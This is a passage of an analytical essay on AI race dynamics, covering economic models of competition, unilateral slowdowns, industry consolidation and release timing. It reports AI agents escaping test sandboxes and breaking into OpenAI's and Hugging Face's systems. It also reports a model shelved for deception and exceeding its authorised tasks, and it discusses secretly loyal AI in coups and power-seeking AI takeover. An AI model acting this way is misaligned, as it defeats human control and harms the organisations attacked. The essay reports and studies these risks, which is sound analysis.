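- If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a reasonable rival would soon follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, although a larger one would help. The exact months matter little, but companies could realistically be tempted to wait for proof. A company that knows an auditor will report on its rival next month has a good reason to delay its own decision until then.

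Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how capable it is. Armstrong and colleagues found that companies take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) shows that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because the stronger one will probably win anyway. States that learn they are close take more risks to get ahead. The added risk-taking outweighs the reduced competition when the slightest lead guarantees victory, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When luck plays a larger part, openness about capabilities usually makes the race safer.

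A lead in frontier AI may not have much effect on who wins so far, given how often the lead on OpenRouter has changed. In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the prize, though Gan chose how much a lead matters to fit the speed of racing he assumed. But the leading developers are also close together, and close rivals are the ones that become more reckless when they learn about each other's capabilities. An evaluator might reassure rivals without that side effect by confirming that a company had slowed down but not publishing how capable its internal models were.

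### One company slows down alone

Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three companies in his model holds back permanently and the other two choose their best response. His table compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for all three. All three start with a research share of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one company holds back | Catastrophe if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit |
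|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the restrained company cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three together, and its rivals slow from 50% to 35%. Most of the benefit comes from the company's own restraint. If its rivals hadn't reacted, the chance of a catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%, and their slower pace lowers it further to 57%. But by Gan's formulas, the company's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%.

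When one company holds back, its rivals don't always slow down too. Their chances of winning improve and the contest between them becomes more even, so a month's head start shifts their odds by more. But they also expect more from the prize already, so the same shift adds proportionally less to what they have. With three companies, a small act of restraint makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each company keeps anyway. If it is worth less, they speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly at this threshold, where a small act of restraint has almost no effect on rivals and only a large one slows them.

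Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments. In their model, as UChicago Harris explains, if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

The two models differ mainly in what a slower company does with its resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that slows down puts the freed resources into safety. Its rival then has less speed to match, so it can also slow down and become safer. In Gan's model, every company spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research. A slower company uses the freed computing power to serve customers, and the danger falls only because safety knowledge has more time to build up. A real company that stopped a training run could put its engineers to work on safety, which would fit the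 first model better, or use the spare chips to sell more tokens, which would fit the second.

Both models depend on the commitment being believable. Gan assumes that the restrained company cannot reverse its decision, though a real one usually can. In his model, a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule collapses because each company gains by speeding up again. The companies use much the same reasoning in public. Anthropic has proposed a coordinated slowdown but said that all the leading developers would need to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Fudan University summarises a report with the same argument, that a laboratory which halted alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims. Gan's figures support only part of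 this argument, because a company that stops alone loses its position but still achieves 27% of the benefit of a common rule.

### When companies have slowed down

OpenAI held back at least twice in 2026. Axios reported that Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying inside authorised tasks.

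Giving up a planned release costs money, so it is better evidence of restraint than any statement of principle. OpenAI also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But a model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too. The commercial cost was also limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

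Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as ordinary quality control. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, so there was no faulty product to withdraw, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. This restricts internal use, which rivals would find hardest to observe.

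The delay probably gains the world very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. This estimate comes from a forecasting model, not a measurement, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and no one else is bound by it.

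The estimate doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile. Six weeks of security work could make the next model safer even if that model arrives at almost the same time. The delay might also persuade rivals that Anthropic is willing to give something up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower keeps racing until it catches up, even when both companies are following the restrained strategy. If rivals carried on during these six weeks, that wouldn't prove they would never slow down.

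Some observers doubt that such gestures are enough, or even sincere. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading companies, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

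AI companies have also copied cautious policies from each other. In September 2023, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which tied stronger safeguards to tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. This looks like the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the companies may have been responding to governments as much as to each other.

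### When they have given way

The same policies contain the clearest written evidence that companies take their rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, but in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In the new version, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly.

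This is close to the middle row of the Fudenberg and Koh table, where a company would like to hold back but gains nothing by doing so against a rival that races. It also shows how little others can rely on a voluntary commitment, since Anthropic could drop the pledge when keeping it looked disadvantageous. A rival that had slowed down because it trusted the pledge would have misjudged what Anthropic would do. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run, so a company without a binding commitment may still hold back, though others find it harder to plan around such a decision.

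Other clauses let a company lower its safeguards if a rival lacks them. A footnote in Anthropic's policy of October 2024 said the company might do so if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 said the company's adoption of its measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

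The reasoning is sound for a single company, because protecting a second model does less good if criminals can already get dangerous help from an unprotected one. But a company that relaxes for this reason also gives the next company a reason to relax. OpenAI's clause is meant to prevent this. The company must confirm that the situation has changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two companies that both followed the last condition could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to keep its own stronger than the other's. A third company with no such rule could still lead both to weaken theirs.

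Evidence about testing comes mostly from journalists and former employees. The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May 2024 launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside testers now had only days to assess new models, whereas testers had been given six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

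Automation plausibly explains some of the difference. A computer can repeat thousands of standard questions overnight, and a small update needs less testing than a new kind of model. But automated tests mostly check for problems that people have already thought of. Finding unfamiliar problems requires people to spend time with the model, and a short deadline probably harms this part of the work most.

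Companies have also released models without publishing safety reports first. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the early version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, since a company may finish testing before it finishes writing. But customers and outside researchers had to decide whether to trust these models without seeing the test results.

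### Was competition the cause?

We can't tell from these cases how much competition changes the companies' behaviour, because nobody can observe the same company at the same time with fewer rivals. A monopolist might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, or rushed GPT-4o to please investors. The pauses of 2026 followed a frightening security incident and came amid pressure from employees and the public, so even a company without competitors might have slowed down that year.

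Competition could also have made the same company less careful in some cases and more careful in others. OpenAI may have shortened its tests in 2025 to keep up with Google and shelved a model in 2026 because business customers would have moved to Anthropic if the model had misbehaved. Counting examples of each won't separate these effects, especially because the examples become public in different ways. Companies announce their pauses, while most accounts of rushed testing come from people who were unhappy about it. A careful test that nobody complained about wouldn't be counted at all.

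Kaplan's explanation and the clauses about rivals are more direct evidence, because both give competitors' behaviour as a reason to do less. But that reason could be an excuse. A company that already wanted to drop an expensive commitment would find it more respectable to blame its competitors than to admit it wanted to save money.

The companies probably have better evidence, since each developer knows how many days it spent testing every model, which problems it found and when it moved a release date. Researchers could compare launches that happened to fall just before a rival's with launches that had no rival launch close by, adjusting for how new and capable each model was. If companies regularly tested for less time when a competitor was about to launch, and staff found more problems after release, the case against competition would be much stronger.

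## Would fewer AI companies be safer?

If competition makes AI companies rush, a government might reduce the danger by limiting the number of competitors. It could let companies merge, license only a few, or move the most advanced work into a single project. Economic models of the race mostly support this idea, but they leave out some of the reasons for having several companies, including the fear that whoever controlled the only very capable AI would control everyone else.

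### Risk and the number of companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan varies the number of racing companies while leaving each company's computing power unchanged. An extra company gives the others another rival to beat and a smaller share of the total danger to worry about. The threshold that a month's delay must meet rises from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

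These figures are based on the assumption that the industry's total danger depends on how fast the companies work, not on how many there are. Gan also considers the case where each company adds a fixed amount of danger. The table compares the two assumptions. The research share is again a share of computing power, and the model caps it at 95%. The figures for one company and in the last two columns follow from Gan's formulas.

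| Companies | Research share if total danger is fixed | Chance of a catastrophe | Research share if each company adds danger | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 6% | 0.33% | 4% |
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 34% | 87% |

More companies mean more risk under both assumptions. If total danger is fixed, companies race harder as rivals arrive, until they reach the cap. If each company adds its own danger, five companies work no faster than two, because each one's expected share of the prize is smaller while the business it keeps anyway is unchanged. The risk is still higher, because a catastrophe can start at any of the five. A merger that kept both companies' experiments going would therefore end a contest without removing a source of danger. Keeping out a newcomer would prevent both additional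 competition and an additional source of danger.

Risk falls most when the number of companies goes from two to one. A single company has no competitor to beat and bears all of the hazard to its own business, so it behaves as three companies would under a common rule.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more companies mean more risk, but they assume the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Dividing the pool among more companies shifts it from safety towards speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company has 400 engineers working on speed and 800 on safety. If it is split into four companies of 300, each with half its staff on speed and half on safety, the industry has 600 people working on speed. Unless the companies share their findings, only 150 people have worked on the safety of whichever model arrives first. The assumption of a fixed pool fits a merger or a break-up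 better than the arrival of a new company, which would bring new money.

In their model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely if the market is below the critical size at which companies start racing towards an expected loss, but more likely if the market is above it. A company with few rivals expects to gain from AGI, so it has a reason to avoid a catastrophe, and with more chips and staff it can do more safety work without falling behind. In a crowded race, the extra resources probably go mostly into speed. A limit on chips could therefore reduce safety in an industry of two or three companies, even if it would improve safety with ten.

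In Polborn's model, unlike in some others that support consolidation, extra rivals can make the players less reckless. But a practical argument for having fewer companies is that three can agree on safety standards more easily than thirty. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a forum post about the dangers of centralised AI, concedes this.

### What a monopolist would still get wrong

A single AI company would have no competitor to undercut its prices. In the earlier Cournot example, going from two sellers to one raised the price from 4.00 to 5.50. A monopolist might also keep its best models to itself. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that competition gives companies a very strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. The more capable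 AI became, the more the public would lose without that incentive.

Outsiders would also find it harder to judge the monopolist's work. When several companies sell similar models, researchers can compare how often each model fails, and rivals have a commercial motive to expose each other's faults. Companies may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors.

A monopolist would still ignore most of the harm to other people. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points by accepting a delay that cost it $5 billion. The delay would save the company only $1 billion in expected losses, so the company would refuse. If the catastrophe would also cost everyone else $50 trillion, the delay would save them $50 billion in expected losses, ten times what it cost the company.

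Gan's figure of 6% for a single company also depends on patient investors. If they discounted future profits at 9% a year instead of 3%, the risk under his formulas would be 12%, still far below the 53% for two companies. But the single-company figures apply only if the company has no competitors anywhere in the world, and a merger in the United States would still leave Chinese competitors.

### When control is the catastrophe

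*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that control of very capable AI by one company or government is a catastrophic risk in its own right. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks.

1. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help. Leaders with an AI workforce could replace these people with systems loyal only to them.

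2. The loyalty could be secret. AI systems in an army or a ministry might seem to serve the state while really serving whoever trained them, and inspectors might not notice.

3. A few senior people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain power until they were ready to stage a coup.

The number of projects affects each of these steps. Forethought points out that a single project has no rival with similar abilities and no commercial pressure to release its best systems. Fewer independent experts would be able to detect a hidden loyalty in its systems. The project would also be closer to the government, because it would not have to compete with other companies for the president's attention. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

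*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a slower route that needs no coup. Governments that are desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, and security concerns then draw them into partnership with the state. Eventually they can punish a country or a disfavoured firm by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho calls this a tail risk. The process depends on the leading companies staying ahead of cheaper imitators.

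Nobody can reliably quantify these dangers. But people have staged coups with much weaker tools, so the argument does not depend on any new motive.

### Is one dangerous developer better than several?

People who worry more about losing control of AI reply that several dangerous developers are worse than one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) imagines officials who accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind a rival seems worse. It warns that if several powers reason this way, the result is "global Russian roulette". If four powers each run an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

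On those numbers, having one developer instead of four would reduce the risk by 24 percentage points. For someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is as bad as losing control of AI, the change would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of such a dictatorship by more than 24 points.

Forethought doubts that centralisation would reduce the risk that much. Regulators could restrain several western companies without merging them. If the United States gathered its AI work into one project, China might do the same and try harder to steal the results. The American project could pool everyone's chips and build a longer lead, which would give it time to slow down later, but slowing down might be hard to justify if politicians had set up the project to beat China. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it concentrates power, though it is very uncertain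 about this.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a different argument for having more AIs. They consider AIs that act on their own and seek power, and suppose that each new one has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single AI that dominated the world would then have only a 10% chance of being on humanity's side, whereas if there were many AIs, about a tenth of them would be and may protect people. The philosophers admit that people could also die in wars between AIs, as civilians do in human wars.

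However, having several companies doesn't guarantee several powerful AIs. In one simple model, the first AI wins if it can attack before the second has prepared its defences. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, the second AI must be less than 20 days behind to defend itself in time. So companies may have to be very closely matched for their AIs to keep each other in check, and closely matched companies have the most to gain from cutting corners on safety.

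### Does variety spread the risk?

If banks, hospitals and power companies all depended on one dominant model, a hidden flaw could disable them in the same week, and they would have nothing to switch to. Having several suppliers would help only if their models failed in different ways.

Leading models have a lot in common. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) traces today's language models to the Transformer, which Google researchers designed. It cites an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. Newcomers often hire people from the market leaders, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Some rivals also share investors. Alphabet, for example, owns Google DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic.

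The next table shows why shared flaws matter. It assumes four companies, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure.

| Cause of the failures | At least one company fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws | 34% | 0.01% |
| About half from a shared flaw | 23% | 5% |
| One shared flaw | 10% | 10% |

Having a variety of models helps when customers can switch to one that works, because all four companies are very unlikely to fail at once. But variety makes things worse if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, as it may be when one AI escapes control or one model helps terrorists make a pathogen. Shared flaws also weaken the argument for having many AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each AI's values as independent of the others', but if every developer used the same faulty training method, a hundred AIs might all be hostile.

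Theft of a model's weights is another case in which one failure may be enough. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, so the overall effect is unclear.

Researchers could partly measure how much the leading models' weaknesses overlap by trying the same attacks on all of them and counting how often an attack works on several. Low overlap would strengthen the case for buying from several suppliers, but it wouldn't show that having more developers makes the world safer.

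### Forces that may reduce the number anyway

The market may concentrate even if no government wants it to. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, when many companies competed at a loss until one or a few survived and earned monopoly profits.

The most obvious limit on the number of companies is the cost of training. As it rises, a market of a given size can support fewer of them. In the Cournot example, the market could support four companies at a training cost of 3, but only two at a cost of 6. If the number of buyers also doubled, it could support four again. Korinek and Vipra don't know whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

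Wider use also gives the leader more data for improving its model. Korinek and Vipra think this effect is real but limited, because user data isn't the main source of improvement. They also cite Joshua Gans, who showed that companies behind the leader can benefit more from extra data than the leader does if each piece adds less than the last. Customer loyalty may protect a leader better than data does.

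A third force, less familiar from other industries, is that the company with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. It would weaken if each improvement became much harder to find than the last. If it doesn't weaken, the leader could gain a monopoly without a merger or a competition authority's approval.

So far the market has also become less concentrated. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A little over a year later, 16 developers had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But by late 2025, the number of closed-model developers had levelled off.

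Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could counter the feedback loop by making companies share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools. Both measures would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety may have to take priority over competition if AI comes to pose serious safety risks.

### Between one company and many

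Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so they have room to pursue both safety and new capabilities. This would keep some price competition and some basis for comparing companies, but it may not make the race safe. In Gan's model, two companies still run a 53% risk, so the government would probably also have to limit their speed.

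The same researchers see merit in a public project that puts safety before speed, because private companies in their model slow down when a rival credibly slows down. This would work only if the project had a real chance of success, since companies have little reason to adjust to a rival that nobody expects to win. Its managers would also have to resist pressure to catch up, or the project would become another competitor in the race.

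Other proposals go further and would replace private development at the frontier. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, with reservations about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a coalition of democratic countries with fixed voting shares and a time limit. It says countries outside the coalition should receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

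A public project could preserve competition for customers. In one design that Forethought describes, a single project trains the most capable models, and many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. Buyers would keep some of the benefits of price competition, while only one organisation in the participating countries would work at the frontier. But a company with rivals has to serve its customers well to survive, whereas only the rules would make the head of a monopoly project keep supplying resellers, and that person might become powerful enough to change the rules.

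## Does competition make companies release models too early?

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies how companies choose a release date when nobody is sure the product is safe. It finds that competition can make companies release too early or too late, and that a company without rivals can also release too early. A government could regulate when AI companies release their models without changing the number of companies.

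### One company decides

Suppose a company has just finished training an AI model and doesn't know whether it is safe. It can release the model now, or spend one period testing it and then decide whether to release it. A safe model earns the company a profit of 1 in every period it is on sale, and all amounts below are multiples of that profit. An unsafe model causes an accident in the period it is released, and the company then withdraws it.

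| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that the model is unsafe | 0.2 |
| β | Chance that testing detects an unsafe model | 0.75 |
| δ | Weight of the second period relative to the first | 1 |
| L | Liability, or what the company pays after an accident | 4 |
| D | Total harm to society from an accident | 30 |
| C | Benefit to consumers in each period from a safe model | 2 |

The tests never fail a safe model, but they miss a quarter of the unsafe ones. If a model passes, the chance that it is unsafe drops from 20% to 5.9%. The company's expected profits are

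release now: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

test first: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

For society, each period with a safe model is worth 1 + C instead of 1, and an accident costs D instead of L. The results for λ = 0.2 are:

| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Company's expected profit | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Expected value to society | −1.2 | 0.9 |

The company releases at once, although society would be better off if it tested first. Comparing the two formulas shows that the company prefers immediate release whenever

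λ < 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L)

which is 0.25 here. The same calculation for society gives 0.118. If the chance that the model is unsafe lies between those figures, the company releases too early even though it has no rival.

Testing doesn't close the gap completely. If the chance were 40%, the company would test the model and release it if it passed, but dropping it would be better for society.

The company hurries partly because it learns from a release. At λ = 0.2, it expects to break even in the first period, since an 80% chance of earning 1 offsets a 20% chance of losing 4. But by the end of that period it knows for certain whether the model is safe, while testing would have left some doubt. The company stands to lose only 4 because other people bear 26 of the 30 units of harm.

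If the tests detected fewer than half of unsafe models, waiting for the results wouldn't be worthwhile even for society, and the best choice would be to release the model immediately or never. This result depends on the company being able to withdraw the model after one accident. If it couldn't, and the harm recurred in the second period, the company in the example would test first unless the chance that the model was unsafe was below 12.5%.

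### How much should the company pay?

A higher liability can make the company choose as society would. Society's formulas contain 1 + C where the company's contain 1, and D where the company's contain L. Dividing society's values by 1 + C doesn't change which option is better, and it leaves a profit of 1 and an accident cost of D/(1 + C). The company therefore makes the same choice as society if

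L = D/(1 + C) = 30/3 = 10

With that liability, it would expect to lose 0.4 by releasing immediately and earn 0.3 by testing first. Both figures are a third of society's.

Making the company liable for the whole harm of 30 would make it too cautious, because it receives only a third of the benefit from a safe model. It would release at once only if the chance of an unsafe model was below 4.3%, so consumers would have to wait for some models that were safe enough to release now. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so even a well-chosen liability may not deter it from risking a very large catastrophe.

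### A rival arrives

Suppose two companies have each finished a model. If both release at once, they share the customers equally, and each pays for half of any accident that both models cause. If only one releases at first and its model proves safe, that company keeps more than half of the customers after the other releases its own. Choi and colleagues attribute this first-mover advantage to the feedback loops described in the previous section and to how hard it is for customers to leave an assistant that has learned their habits.

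The table shows one company's expected profit, calculated from their formulas. It assumes that each model has a 25% chance of being unsafe, that testing detects every unsafe model, and that the two models have the same flaws. Liability is still 4.

| Share of customers the first company keeps | Both release now | Only this company releases | Only the rival releases | Both test first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
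| 60% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.375 | Both test |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.375 | Either both release or both test |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.375 | Both release |

The companies always earn more if both test first than if both release now. But if the first to release gets a 90% share, each earns more by releasing now, whether or not the other tests. Releasing now raises a company's profit from 0.375 to 0.425 if its rival tests, and from 0.075 to 0.25 if its rival releases. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom.

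Shared flaws make premature release more likely. An early lead is valuable only if both models are safe, because otherwise there is no safe rival to keep out. Both models are safe 75% of the time if their flaws are the same, compared with 56% if their flaws are unrelated. As a result, when the flaws are the same, each company releases whatever its rival does if the first to release keeps more than 83% of customers. That threshold rises to 94% when the flaws are unrelated. The leading models are similar enough that they probably share some flaws.

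At a share of 70%, fear of being left behind can produce the same result. A company earns more by testing if it expects its rival to test, but prefers to release if it expects its rival to release. Both could therefore test, which they would prefer, but a rumour that one is about to launch could make both release. This is the stag hunt described earlier, whereas at 90% the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

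Companies may misjudge what their rivals are doing. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some model work, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

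Nobody has measured the share of customers that an early release secures. The leading model on OpenRouter changes often, which suggests that the share is modest, at least among software developers, who can switch models easily. It could be much larger among users of personal assistants or companies that have rebuilt their work around one model.

Another reason not to blame competition for every premature release is that some would happen without it. Choi and colleagues restrict their two-company analysis to models risky enough that releasing them immediately would lose money if there were no second period. In the example, these are models with more than a 20% chance of being unsafe. Below that threshold, both companies would release immediately even if they coordinated, though society would still want some of those models tested first. Those premature releases are due entirely to low liability,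 so removing the rivalry wouldn't prevent them.

### Waiting for someone else to try it

Competition can also delay a worthwhile release. If two models have the same flaws, a company can let its rival release first and take the risk, then learn from what happens whether its own model is safe.

Suppose the chance of an unsafe model is 28%, testing detects 75% of unsafe models, and the first company to release keeps 60% of customers. A company that releases alone expects to earn 0.03, while the one that waits and watches earns 0.29. If both wait and test, each earns about 0.12. Neither wants to go first, so both wait. Their combined profit is then 0.23, but it would be 0.32 if at least one released.

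Whether this caution harms society depends on how much of the damage companies pay for. If an accident did harm worth 12, a liability of 4 would be right under the formula above, and the delay would hurt both consumers and the companies. If it did harm worth 30, society would be better off because the companies waited.

When Choi and colleagues set liability equal to one period's profit, they found that competition tends to make companies release models too early at the lower end of the risks they studied and wait too long at somewhat higher risks. In that case, if the chance that a model is unsafe is above 73%, no company releases early, whether the companies compete or coordinate.

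Better tests don't always bring companies closer to the choice they would make together. If tests are poor, companies would release early even if they coordinated, because customers would reveal flaws that the tests miss. Competition therefore causes a race to the bottom only when tests are good enough to be worth waiting for. If the companies' models have identical flaws and the first company to release gets a 90% share, tests must detect at least about three-quarters of unsafe models for this to happen.

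### Prices, repairs and disasters

The main analysis has no price competition, so two companies that split the market earn as much per customer as a monopolist would. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues let competition reduce profits and benefit consumers. They find that a small fall in profits can make a race to the bottom more common, because it reduces the companies' joint incentive to release early more than it reduces each company's individual incentive.

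A larger fall in profit per customer can have the opposite effect. In the bottom row of the table above, where both companies release immediately, each would choose to test first if competition cut that profit by 30%. An early lead is worth less when each customer brings in less profit. Strong price competition could therefore make companies less eager to be first, although this calculation leaves out other ways they might try to recover profits, such as testing less thoroughly.

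The companies in this analysis also can't repair their models. They use tests only to decide whether to release a model or give up on it, whereas real developers use test results to fix problems. Being able to fix problems makes waiting more valuable than the example suggests. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out spending on safety, and they recommend adding it.

The assumption that a company can withdraw an unsafe model after one period is more questionable for the worst risks. A company can switch off a faulty customer-service system within days, but withdrawal comes too late if a model has already helped someone make a pathogen or if its flaws have stayed hidden for years. Learning from a release is also useful only if people can still apply what they learned after an accident.

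### When the danger starts before release

Testing a model can itself cause harm, though Choi and colleagues treat it as harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could hack computer systems. The agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out much of the attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it concluded in its technical report that the protections on its public products would have detected the attack.

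Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic's incidents also involved models it had deliberately tested without their normal cyber safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped internal test environments that summer.

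A rule that covered only public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and longer testing might have given the agents more opportunities to attack. The incident also does not prove that competition was to blame. OpenAI's agents had been communicating in unexpected ways since May and had caused an outage in early July. A less hurried company might have stopped the tests sooner, but a company without rivals could also have missed these warnings.

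The example can include harm from testing. At a 20% chance of an unsafe model, society gains 0.9 if the company tests first and the tests do no harm. That gain disappears if testing an unsafe model does 15% as much harm as releasing it (0.2 × 15% × 30 = 0.9). If testing does more harm than that, society would be better off if the company neither tested nor released the model. Testing before release is therefore worthwhile only if the tests are much better contained than the product would be.

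Even so, many rules and proposals have focused on release. In June 2026, Amodei argued that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, that month's newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes an order by President Trump that asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. By November, Amodei was also proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that the law limit how fast AI may improve itself.

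It still makes sense to apply some rules at release. Release gives millions of people, including criminals, access to a model. The release date is also public, so a regulator can tell whether a company has followed a rule. Internal use is much harder to check, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* found that this makes it harder for companies to trust each other's restraint. Rules on release therefore work better against misuse by customers than against loss of control inside a company.

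### What a restricted release costs

Anthropic restricted its models in several ways in 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company held back its Mythos model for four months. Anthropic had trained Mythos by February but at first gave access only to a few partners, who used it to strengthen their cyber defences, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

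Waiting hurts customers even if the model turns out to be safe. In the one-company example, testing first cuts consumers' expected benefit from 3.2 to 1.6, because they lose a whole period of use. It also cuts the company's expected earnings from a safe model by 0.8. But expected harm falls from 6 to 1.5, which makes the wait worthwhile, though it might not be if the danger were smaller or the model more useful. Customers may also wait longer for lower prices, since developers of closed models mostly cut prices by releasing new versions.

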